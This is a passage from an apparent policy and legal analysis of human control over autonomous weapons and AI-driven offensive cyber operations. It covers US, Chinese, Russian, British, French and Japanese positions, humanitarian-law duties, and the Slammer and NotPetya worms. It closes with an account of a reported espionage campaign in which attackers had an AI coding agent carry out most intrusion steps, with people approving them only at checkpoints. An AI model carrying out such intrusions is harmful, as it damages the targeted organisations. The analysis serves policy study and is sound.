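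Neither text gives a reason for the exclusion. A plausible reason is that cyber operations already had a separate approval process, most of it secret. NSPM-13, a classified 2018 presidential memorandum, allowed the president to delegate some authority over offensive cyber operations to the defense secretary. Such orders determine who may launch an operation, but it is not publicly known whether they also restrict what software may decide during one.

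The exclusion has an odd result if a commander wants to stop the air-defence headquarters from sharing its radar tracks. The directive applies to the design of an autonomous jammer that finds and blocks the headquarters' radio links, because the jammer uses non-kinetic force. The jammer must allow appropriate human judgment, and it must stop or consult an operator if it cannot keep to its limits. The directive imposes neither requirement on software that shuts down the headquarters' servers, though the effect may be the same.

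Deleting the exclusion would only partly close this gap. Because the colonel chose particular servers, the directive would probably classify the software as semi-autonomous even though it chooses every machine along the way. The definitions depend on who selects the targets, and a hospital computer that the software passes through is not a target. If the colonel had ordered the software to disable any server carrying radar data, it would look autonomous, but it might still be exempt from senior review because it uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Deleting the exclusion would mainly add requirements for realistic testing against an enemy who adapts and for an interface that shows operators which actions the system will take. It would also require the system to stop or consult them.

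The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they would not start selecting targets beyond those an authorised human operator had chosen. This requirement would have suited software in a closed network particularly well, but the 2023 version does not repeat this wording.

The US Defense Department's 2020 AI principles apply to its AI in general, including cyber tools. One requires personnel to exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care, and another calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Neither specifies a decision that a person must make.

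### What changed in the United States in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force. It also required companies to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company. For a time, Anthropic's contract therefore limited autonomy in a way that the government's own directive did not.

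On 5 June 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which instructs agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system on which American forces depend. It also rescinds the Biden administration's memorandum NSM-25 and its associated guidance. That guidance included an October 2024 framework that forbade agencies to use AI to remove a human from the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress stated a similar policy in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which a presidential memorandum cannot repeal.

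The new memorandum does not require a human in the loop for nuclear or any other weapons. It requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop would satisfy this definition. The definition sets no deadline for corrective action, so officers might also satisfy it by repairing the damage after a fast operation has ended. But the memorandum has no exception for cyber operations. It covers AI across the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, including cyber tools that the directive leaves out. The White House also ordered a classified annex, whose rules may be stricter or looser.

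The memorandum gave the defense secretary, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, says this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The update must respect the chain of command and conform to the memorandum's policy of faster adoption. The White House did not tell the department whether to keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it did not mention the cyber exclusion.

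A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how he would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported similar concerns among Democrats in Congress. In July, while the update was pending, Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) proposed updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

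The deadline has passed, but there is no sign of a reissued directive in reporting up to early December. The January 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without publishing it.

### The new targeting doctrine

Doctrine, which guides how forces plan and fight, can change before formal policy does. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, which is how the armed forces decide what to strike. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report in June as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

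A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, in which a human initiates actions. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (human on the loop). It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The chapter uses "may" to describe a possible future and does not authorise any particular weapon. The same document warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight, calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them, and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. Even so, it gives the pace of combat as a reason to remove the human, which applies at least as strongly to cyber operations as to missiles.

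The doctrine also counts a human as in the loop when they initiate an action, which is looser than requiring a person to approve each action. By that definition, the colonel is in the loop for the whole intrusion after giving a single order. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This may be true of current practice, but it does not contradict a doctrine about future systems, and "critical" is as open to interpretation as Bessent's "major".

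### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced on 30 September that he would create an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. The leaders of the planning effort, Project Agincourt, issued a memo on 30 November that set 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They plan to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027.

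The command is still only a plan. The president can establish a combatant command under existing law, but the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would authorise a similar command with more limited purchasing powers.

The new command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap "unmanned capabilities" in large numbers. The wording Vincent quotes does not cover cyber operations or change the standard of human judgment. The command would probably increase the number of weapons subject to Directive 3000.09, but AI-run cyber operations would remain outside both the directive and the command's stated mission.

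More autonomous systems also mean more to monitor. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said their system's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets on responsible AI. The department also has few people working on its responsible AI guidelines, and the division that helps teach them had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a memo that does not bind like a directive. The uncertainty about monitoring still matters because keeping a human on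 the loop requires someone to watch the system.

### China

China has a narrow definition of the autonomous weapons it opposes. Its 2022 working paper for the CCW talks divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. Unacceptable weapons have five basic characteristics:

- They are lethal, with a sufficient payload and the means to kill.
- No human intervenes in or controls them during the whole process of carrying out a task.
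- Nobody can terminate them once they have started.
- They kill indiscriminately, regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- They evolve, learning from their surroundings and expanding their abilities beyond human expectations.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable, the definition covers almost no weapon that a state might want. A commander has little use for a machine that kills indiscriminately and cannot be switched off, and humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks. A drone that selected and killed its own targets would fall outside the definition if an operator could recall it.

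China says acceptable weapons may have "a high degree of autonomy" as long as they are "always under human control". It explains that people must be able to suspend them at any time and use them in accordance with humanitarian law. This describes a human on the loop. A weapon that nobody can stop, but that neither learns nor attacks indiscriminately, would fit neither China's definition of acceptable weapons nor its definition of unacceptable ones.

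The colonel's software has no lethal payload, so it would not be an unacceptable weapon. The paper requires that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time, which would be hard in a closed network, but it covers weapon systems and sets no rule for cyber operations. China also has no known public rules on who must authorise an offensive cyber operation or what software may decide during one. Its diplomats have long spoken in general terms against the militarisation of cyberspace.

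Xi's statement in Shenzhen that AI should always remain under human control nearly repeats China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The initiative asks organisations that develop AI to ensure that it "always remains under human control", in a passage on making the technology explainable and traceable. A separate passage urges major countries to be prudent and responsible with military AI. Xi was therefore probably restating a general Chinese position on AI safety.

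### Russia

Russia accepts that humans should control autonomous weapons but rejects an international standard for how they do so. In its working papers for the CCW talks, it has argued that the specific forms and methods of control should remain "at the discretion of States". It objects to "meaningful human control" and similar terms, arguing that they have no general standing in law and only politicise the discussion. It also considers existing humanitarian law sufficient and sees no need for a new treaty.

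The legal part of this objection has some force because states have not agreed on a definition. But the discretion Russia prefers is no more precise, and it makes each government the judge of its own compliance. Russia's papers mention several ways to control a weapon, including limits on its targets, area and time of operation, and a means for an operator to intervene or deactivate it. These resemble the limits in the CCW rolling text. The disagreement is mainly about whether other states could hold Russia to them.

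Russia has described lethal autonomous weapons as unmanned technical means, other than munitions, that carry out combat and support missions without any operator involvement. This definition excludes AI-guided missiles and any system in which an operator plays even a small part. It suits drones and ground vehicles better than software. Russia's papers give no standard for cyber operations, so under this position its commanders can decide how much of an intrusion to automate.

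### Britain

The British Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person may be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operational parameters beforehand. The ministry rejects a fixed rule of real-time supervision, partly because a ship's defences may have to fire at a very fast missile before a human could react. British policy therefore openly accepts limits authorised in advance, whereas American policy accepts them through a design standard.

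The UK government has not adopted an official definition of autonomous weapons, although a House of Lords committee asked for one in 2023. It says it will not develop weapons that lack context-appropriate human involvement. Since the government decides what a context requires, this promise can allow a good deal of autonomy.

Whether Britain should go further became a public issue in 2026. 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian news item mainly about the American doctrine, mentions a Financial Times report that Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war. This brief secondhand mention is weak evidence of what ministers are considering. The 2022 policy never required a person to choose each target, because setting parameters could already count as human involvement. A change might therefore affect military practice and ministers' assurances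 more than it would affect the written standard.

The British defence ministry's ethical principles cover all AI in defence, so they would apply to a military cyber tool. They call for clear human responsibility and an understanding of the system. Britain has also published principles for offensive cyber operations. The National Cyber Force, which combines personnel from the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, set them out in *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023). Under these principles, operations should be accountable, precise and calibrated. Accountability involves ministers, legal safeguards and parliamentary oversight. Precision concerns the timing and targeting of an effect, and calibration means assessing its likely impact, including the risk of escalation.

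If the colonel served in the National Cyber Force, these principles would require someone to find out whether a civilian airport depended on the servers and to consider how the enemy might interpret the shutdown. They do not determine which choices the software may make after it enters the network, so it could achieve a precise effect by a route that no human had reviewed.

### France

France distinguishes between fully and partially autonomous lethal weapons. In 2019 the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, said that France refused to entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped all human control. The ministry's ethics committee developed the distinction in a 2021 opinion.

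The committee defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own operating rules beyond the framework set for its use, particularly on engaging targets, and can decide to engage without the command having assessed the situation. France renounces such weapons. With a partially autonomous weapon, the command assesses the situation and assigns tasks on its own responsibility. These tasks may include identifying and engaging a target. The command limits them in space and time and sets other conditions.

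France's position allows a weapon to attack without a person approving that attack. Whether France allows a particular weapon depends mainly on whether the machine can change its own instructions and whether commanders have assessed the situation. These criteria are more specific than the British word "context". They could also exclude more systems than China's definition does, because a weapon can be fully autonomous under the French position even if it is neither indiscriminate nor impossible to stop.

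This line would be difficult to draw for software, though. A program that chooses another route after an administrator closes the first is probably following its rules. One that writes new attack code and revises its plan after finding an unexpected machine may be changing its rules, depending on how broadly its commanders worded the mission. The committee was writing about lethal weapons and did not have to settle this question.

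France's public doctrine on offensive military cyber operations, released in 2019, places the cyber defence commander under the authority of the president and the orders of the chief of the defence staff. It stresses strict control of political, legal and military risks, partly because an effect can spread through connected systems. The doctrine identifies who answers for an operation but does not require a person to approve each technical step.

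### Japan

Japan opposes lethal weapons that operate without human involvement and says it does not intend to develop them. In 2025 its defence ministry issued guidelines for research on military equipment that uses AI. The guidelines exclude such weapons and require reviews according to risk. Like the British and French positions, Japan's position does not specify how much human involvement is enough.

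Japan's cyber legislation is much more specific about people. In May 2025 parliament passed two laws on "active cyber defence", due to take full effect by 2027. They allow the police and the Self-Defense Forces to enter a computer from which a serious attack is coming and neutralise it, for example by deleting the malicious program. This is a cyber effect operation, despite its defensive purpose.

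The head of the National Police Agency designates officers with the necessary knowledge. They may act when the matter is urgent and leaving the attack alone would risk serious harm. Before acting, the police must get approval from an independent oversight commission and, if the computer appears to be abroad, consult the foreign minister. The prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces to join when an attack appears to come from abroad, is especially sophisticated and organised, and requires their particular capabilities. The National Public Safety Commission, which supervises the police, must have requested or agreed to this.

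These rules specify which official must agree before a cyber operation enters someone else's computer, which none of the weapons policies does. They also allow the police or the forces to act first and notify the oversight commission afterwards if there is no time to ask. The faster the attack, the more often they are likely to need this exception, which replaces prior approval with review after the event.

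The laws set no rule about AI. They require authorisation for a measure, so how much software can do without new approval depends largely on how broad one measure can be. If the commission approves an action against a single server, software that follows the attack to a second server should need new approval. If it approves action against a whole network of hijacked computers, the software may make thousands of choices under one decision, as the colonel's software does. The laws also cover only emergencies short of an armed attack on Japan, so they do not govern cyber operations in a war.

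### The positions compared

None of the six states requires a person to approve every attack by an autonomous weapon. Britain, France and Japan have published rules or doctrine on who is responsible for a cyber operation, but these do not specify which decisions in an operation are made by people and which by software.

| State | Standard | What it permits | Cyber operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Autonomous weapons, usually after senior review; supervised defensive weapons without it | Directive 3000.09 excludes them in both versions; general AI principles and the 2026 memorandum apply, without a rule on human approval |
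| China | "Always under human control" for acceptable autonomous weapons | A high degree of autonomy if people can suspend the weapon; opposition only to weapons with five extreme characteristics | Silent in its paper on autonomous weapons; no known public rule on authorisation |
| Russia | Forms and methods of control "at the discretion of States" | Whatever Russia considers adequately controlled and lawful | Silent in its papers on autonomous weapons |
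| Britain | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Attacks under real-time supervision or within parameters that people set beforehand | Operations must be accountable, precise and calibrated; no rule on which steps software may decide |
| France | No fully autonomous lethal weapons | Partially autonomous weapons that engage targets within limits set by the command | Doctrine assigns command and requires control of risks; no rule on approval of each step |
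| Japan | No fully autonomous lethal weapons without human involvement | Weapons with some human involvement, in an unspecified amount | The 2025 laws specify who must authorise neutralisation outside armed conflict, with an urgent exception; silent on AI |

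## What the law requires of human decisions in cyber operations

The drafters of the first US directive on autonomous weapons left out cyber tools because they were short of time and did not want to complicate the subject further, according to *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021), a book from the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE). Humanitarian law makes no such exception, and unlike the declarations it binds states. Its rules do not mention a human in the loop, but they require attackers to check their target, weigh the expected harm to civilians and take precautions. Most of these duties apply only if the operation counts as an "attack".

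The main legal text is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. China, Russia, Britain, France and Japan are parties to it. The United States is not, but the UNIDIR report *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026) classes the Protocol's rules on attacks as customary law, which binds every state.

The rules on attacks apply only in armed conflict. Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers of the Netherlands Defence Academy assume in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025) that most offensive cyber operations take place outside armed conflict. Peacetime law restricts what one state may do to another's networks, but it does not specify which decisions a person must make. NATO CCDCOE's *Scenario 20* records a debate over even the basic question of whether a violation of sovereignty is unlawful in itself.

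In Liivoja and Väljataga's book, Peter Margulies, an American law professor, proposes a standard for automated responses to an intrusion. He would give the victim state some latitude if it had taken four precautions: reconnaissance, coordination, repair and a review of any mistakes. This is only a proposal, so a clear promise of human control would add more to existing law in peacetime than in war.

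### When a cyber operation is an attack

The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Typing a command is not violent, so lawyers judge a cyber operation by its effects. They widely agree that an operation is an attack if one can reasonably expect it to kill or injure people, or to damage or destroy objects. Several states, including the United States, also count foreseeable indirect harm. NATO CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a collection of national positions, gives the example of an operation against a power grid that cuts off a hospital's electricity and kills patients in intensive care.

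States disagree about whether disabling a computer without physically damaging it is an attack. Israel says an operation that causes loss of function is an attack only if physical damage causes that loss or is likely to follow from it. It points out that some electronic warfare, psychological warfare and economic sanctions also harm an enemy without physical damage, and that the law has never treated them as attacks. Ireland objects that essential rules might then not cover an operation that disables a civilian banking or electricity network. The ICRC also treats operations that cause loss of function as attacks.

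The *Tallinn Manual*, an unofficial restatement of the law, takes a middle position. A group of experts wrote it under the auspices of NATO's CCDCOE and published an expanded edition in 2017. Most of them would treat an operation that causes a loss of function as an attack if someone had to replace physical parts to restore it. The CCDCOE's *Scenario 28* applies this approach and concludes that an operation that would leave computer consoles beyond repair would be an attack.

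Biggio and Kastelic found that 24 states mentioned the term "attack" in their published positions. Twelve took the wider view, six took the narrower one, and six did not commit themselves. These counts depend partly on interpretation. New Zealand's position includes loss of functionality "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic take this to mean permanent loss and discuss it with the narrower positions, but NATO CCDCOE lists New Zealand among the states with a wider view.

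Suppose that the colonel's software shuts down the air-defence servers and that enemy technicians restore them the next day by reinstalling programs. Nobody expects injury or physical damage. National positions classify this operation differently:

| Position | Is the shutdown an attack? |
|---|---|
| Israel | No |
| Denmark | No, unless it would foreseeably lead to deaths or physical destruction |
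| *Tallinn Manual* majority | No, unless somebody has to replace physical parts |
| France | Yes, because the enemy has to act to restore the service |
| Germany | Probably, because harmful effects on electronic systems are enough |
| Costa Rica | Yes, even if the loss is temporary and reversible |
| United States | Unclear; its 2016 statement lists factors to consider but sets no fixed test |

The collection includes no Chinese position, and the American position is open-ended, so the legal definition of an attack would not give Washington and Beijing a ready-made definition of a "major military action".

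A related dispute is whether data is an "object". If it is, deleting it can count as damage. Only 11 states have addressed this question, according to Biggio and Kastelic. Seven treat data as an object, two do not, and two want further study.

Most cyber operations fall below the threshold for an attack, even on a wide definition. France says that most of its own wartime cyber operations fall below it because they mainly gather information or jam the enemy's propaganda. Germany and Costa Rica both exclude mere intrusion and the copying of data. Reconnaissance, access and movement inside a network will therefore rarely be attacks in themselves, although software makes the most decisions during movement.

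### What applies below the threshold

Before an attack, those responsible must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and refrain from attacking if the expected harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. These rules on proportionality and precautions do not apply to cyber operations below the threshold of an attack.

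Biggio and Kastelic illustrate the difference with malware aimed at the control system of a power grid. The grid supplies two data centres, one holding military simulations and the other civilian social security records. If the planners expect electrical failures and fires, the operation is an attack under both views. If they expect the malware only to delete data, it is an attack only under the wider view. In that case, the wider view requires the planners to weigh the loss of the social security records against the military advantage, and malware that spread uncontrollably through both centres' data would be indiscriminate and unlawful. The narrower view imposes neither limit.

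The wider view can also favour cyber operations. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. If data is a possible target, the attacker may have to delete it instead of destroying the building that houses it.

One precautionary duty, to take "constant care" to spare civilians, applies to all military operations in a conflict, including those below the threshold of an attack. The *Tallinn Manual* experts took this to require awareness of the situation throughout a cyber operation, not only during its preparation. That standard could be demanding for software that works unobserved, but it does not specify how much harm should stop an operation.

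It is less clear which other rules apply. Biggio and Kastelic say armed forces must still direct operations below the threshold at military objectives, but in their data-centre scenario they treat the rules on distinction as not applying either. The United States says such operations must be consistent with military necessity and should follow the general principles of the law of war. Pouw and Pijpers report disagreement over whether humanitarian law governs these operations at all.

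Pouw and Pijpers imagine two allied states that use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. The malware chooses and exploits its own targets, disables military systems and causes severe knock-on effects for civilians. One state considers this an attack and has to apply all the targeting rules, while the other considers it an ordinary military operation and does not. Pouw and Pijpers worry that states will design operations to stay just under the threshold for an attack. This is a reasonable concern, although a state could not avoid the rules if deaths or physical damage were foreseeable.

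### Whether a person must make the judgment

The Protocol imposes the duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC infers that people must make the necessary judgments themselves. In 2019 it said of AI in physical and cyber weapons that "their design and use must enable combatants to make these judgements". This wording appears to rule out a tool whose users cannot tell what it will attack, but it does not require human approval of every step.

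Proportionality is the best argument for the ICRC's position. No common unit measures civilian harm and military advantage, so somebody has to judge whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist, points out that software would have to learn this rule from precise labels, which are almost impossible to produce. The rule's vagueness is also useful because it leaves room for others to challenge a commander's decision and for the commander to explain it.

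Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor and former military legal adviser, takes the opposite view in Liivoja and Väljataga's book. He argues that the Protocol requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it, and that states in the CCW talks have not agreed that the law requires human involvement in selecting and engaging targets. He cites the researcher Merel Ekelhof's example of an F-16 pilot who cannot see the target in bad weather. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has already reviewed the target, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, and a guidance system steers the bomb. The pilot does no legal analysis, and militaries routinely conduct such strikes.

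Ekelhof's example shows that the law does not require human judgment at the last moment. The example gives less support to the use of software that selects its own targets, because people had examined that particular target beforehand.

Jensen's main argument is that the law exists to protect people, so if software could apply it better than an officer, requiring the officer's judgment would lead to more deaths. Jensen would instead require the best possible application of the law, whether by a person or by software. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2019 that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself".

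But he assumes that machines cannot yet judge as humans do, and he accepts that states may not use a system that cannot comply with the rules. People must therefore still make any judgment that the software cannot, and must do so before launch if they will have no chance later. So today the two positions require much the same of a commander.

Jensen and the ICRC disagree about who should decide when circumstances change in a way that nobody assessed. Jensen would let sufficiently capable software weigh the new facts, while the ICRC's position implies that the decision should return to a person. Jensen is right that no rule requires human approval of each action. But for proportionality, the ICRC's answer is more convincing until someone shows that software can judge it reliably.

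A commander might argue that supervising software at machine speed was not feasible. This is plausible for a defender who had no slower option, but less persuasive from someone who chose the fast tool, because the precautions rules also apply to the choice of means. Limits authorised in advance may solve part of the problem, provided that whoever sets them has considered the harm the software could still cause within them.

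### Reviewing software that changes after approval

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. US policy also requires such reviews.

The first difficulty with cyber tools is deciding which ones need a review. Alec Tattersall, an Australian air force officer, and Damian Copeland, a military lawyer, note in the same book that the Protocol does not define "weapon". They generally describe a weapon as an instrument designed or used to cause damage or harm. A program that only copies files would probably not qualify, but one that disables servers without damaging them might qualify in one state and not in another. The dispute over loss of function therefore also affects reviews.

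The review also happens at one point in time, while software keeps changing. Developers add new ways into a network, and a learning system may change its own behaviour after release. Jensen says states need follow-up reviews for weapons that change or learn. Repeating the whole review after every minor correction would be impractical, but a change in what the tool can do or which targets it can choose should lead to a new one. For a learning system, reviewers could approve a tested range of behaviour and require the tool to stop if it goes outside that range. Like any pre-authorised limit, this works only if the breach is detected.

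Reviewers must also consider where the tool will run. The same code may be easy to contain in an isolated military network but indiscriminate in one that civilians share. Because reviewers assess the tool's normal and expected use, a particular attack with an approved tool may still be unlawful.

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) write in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. They propose that each review panel include an independent expert on AI governance, and that states deposit the findings with the ICRC within 90 days of the tool being ready for use. States are unlikely to agree, because the findings could reveal the flaws a tool depends on.

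### When the tool exceeds its orders

A state cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts widely treat as stating customary law, the conduct of a state's armed forces is the conduct of the state, even when soldiers exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Software is equipment, not a soldier, but it would make little sense to hold a state responsible when its soldiers depart from their orders and excuse it when its software does.

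Nayak and colleagues agree that autonomy makes no difference to attribution when a state's own forces use the tool. If a government relies on private hackers, their operations are attributable to the state only if it directed or controlled them. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test of "effective control" in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, where it held that financing and equipping a group, and even selecting its targets, were not enough.

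Attributing an act to a state does not establish that the state broke a rule. The duties of precaution require what is feasible, so an accident can happen without a violation if people took proper care. A state may also be responsible even when no individual is guilty of a war crime, because war crimes generally require a culpable state of mind.

Nayak and colleagues propose treaty wording that would make states responsible for harm from autonomous cyber tools, but it includes an exception that could weaken the existing rule. A state would escape responsibility if it showed that the tool had scored above a minimum for human control and that the harm came from an action outside the tool's programmed limits. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines how well the state can understand, predict and override the tool, how much time it has to intervene, and whether it can audit the tool's actions.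 Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that the weights given to these factors are illustrative.

The formula requires a score of 0.98 for a wholly civilian target but only 0.35 for a target with a one-in-ten chance of being civilian. A tool with fairly poor controls could therefore meet the required score for use against a military headquarters. If it then exceeded its limits and damaged a hospital, the exception would let the state deny responsibility.

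### A hospital on the same network

Suppose the colonel's country is at war and is a party to the Protocol. The software's task is to disable the air-defence servers. While looking for a route, it enters a hospital's computer and switches off a program that monitors the network. This also stops the alarms on the intensive-care ward, and a patient dies.

The law required human judgments well before the colonel gave the order. When the state acquired the tool, reviewers had to determine whether its users could direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. If they expected forces to use it on shared networks, they should have tested how it behaved when it reached civilian machines.

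Next, during planning, somebody had to decide that the servers were a military objective, meaning that they contributed effectively to military action and that disabling them offered a definite advantage. Planners also had to find out, as far as feasible, what else was on the network. If they had discovered the hospital and known that the software might switch off programs there, injury would have been foreseeable. The operation would then have been an attack under every national position in the table, including those that do not count loss of function. The planners would have had to consider a different route or a more limited tool, and to weigh the risk to patients against the advantage of disabling the servers.

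The planners could not avoid these duties by declining to look, because the test includes what one could reasonably expect as well as what they knew. If a careful search would not have revealed the hospital, however, a state with the narrower view could still have treated the shutdown as an operation below the threshold. Its planners would have had to take constant care, but not to make a formal assessment of proportionality.

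At launch, the colonel had to judge whether this information was still current. Approval without the necessary checks would not satisfy humanitarian law, even though it would fulfill a promise of human involvement.

No rule required the software to ask the colonel before entering each machine. Passing through the hospital's computer and copying a password would not normally have been an attack. But armed forces must respect and protect medical units at all times, and this duty covers interference with a hospital's work as well as attacks. Japan cites loss of function at medical institutions as a possible violation.

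Once it was clear that the computer belonged to a hospital, the software should have left it alone, and the operation should have stopped if it could not continue safely. In the ICRC's view, a person had to make that decision, either then or beforehand by instructing the software to withdraw from any medical system. In Jensen's view, the software could have made the decision alone if it was able to. If the software could not recognise a hospital and nobody could see where it was, the main legal issue is the decision to launch it into a shared network.

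The colonel's state is responsible for what the software did, including the patient's death, even though nobody ordered the software to enter the hospital. If the planners could have found the connection to the hospital and did not try, the state probably violated its duty to take precautions or its duty of constant care. If they searched properly and the connection was hidden, the state may not have violated either duty. In both cases, once its officers learn what happened, they must stop the software from doing further harm if they still can.

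## What observed and tested cyber operations show

Officers can stop software from doing further harm only if they notice the problem in time and can still reach it. Evidence on how often both conditions are met is limited. Outsiders know of few incidents, and much of the detail comes from the companies whose AI was used. Researchers can repeat a test and count the results, but their simulated networks usually have no defenders who fight back. Armed forces keep most of their cyber operations secret, so outsiders learn about them mainly from speeches and press releases.

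### Slammer and NotPetya

Software was acting faster than people could oversee it long before it involved AI. Slammer, a worm that appeared on 25 January 2003, was code that copied itself from machine to machine. It was 376 bytes long, about the length of three or four sentences. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed its spread from traffic reaching several monitored networks, including an unused one at the University of Wisconsin. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, according to CAIDA, an internet research centre that took part in the work. After about three minutes, the infected machines were sending more than 55 million probes a second. Within ten minutes, Slammer had reached over 90 per cent of the machines it could infect, at least 75,000 in all.

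People responded quickly by ordinary standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking the worm's traffic, which was easy to recognise and safe to block. This relieved the congested networks but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Moore and colleagues concluded that there was "no conceivable way" for administrators to respond to threats of this speed, and that defences had to be automatic. That is true of the ten minutes after release, but Microsoft had published a fix about six months earlier, so the people who ran those machines had had plenty of time to decide whether to install it.

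The Slammer worm contained no instruction to damage anything, but its copies flooded the networks they passed through. This led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines, and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle. An officer who reviewed only the intended effect of such a program would have found no reason to object.

NotPetya, released in June 2017, was designed to be destructive. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but paying did not bring the files back. The American and British governments attributed it to the Russian military in February 2018, and Russia denied responsibility. The attackers hid it in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. According to a 2018 reconstruction in *Wired*, it took 45 seconds to bring down the network of one large Ukrainian bank.

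NotPetya spread through organisations' internal networks rather than by probing the internet at random, as Slammer had. It moved beyond Ukraine despite this apparent limit, because international companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to the rest of their systems. It crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, and it disrupted hospitals in Pennsylvania. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya also reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, which is a good reason to think its creators did not intend it to spread so far, though they may not have cared.

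NotPetya's operators chose the target country, the means of entry and the release date, but they had no practical way to recall the code once it was released. The attack would therefore have satisfied a rule that a human must be involved in starting any major operation.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Operators can keep more control over an AI-run intrusion than over a worm, because they can make it stop and wait. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of where operators chose to do this. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it that November. It attributes the campaign to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude model run programs, against roughly 30 organisations,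 including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

According to Anthropic, the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself. At the busiest times it made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second. People did the remaining 10 to 20 per cent. They chose the targets and then intervened at a few points:

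- before the AI moved from reconnaissance to breaking in
- before it used stolen passwords to go further into a network
- when someone had to decide which data to take and keep.

Anthropic illustrates this with two sequences. In the first, the AI spends one to four hours mapping a target, finding a flaw, preparing an attack and carrying it out, and a person spends two to ten minutes on review and approval. In the second, the AI spends two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spends five to twenty minutes on review.

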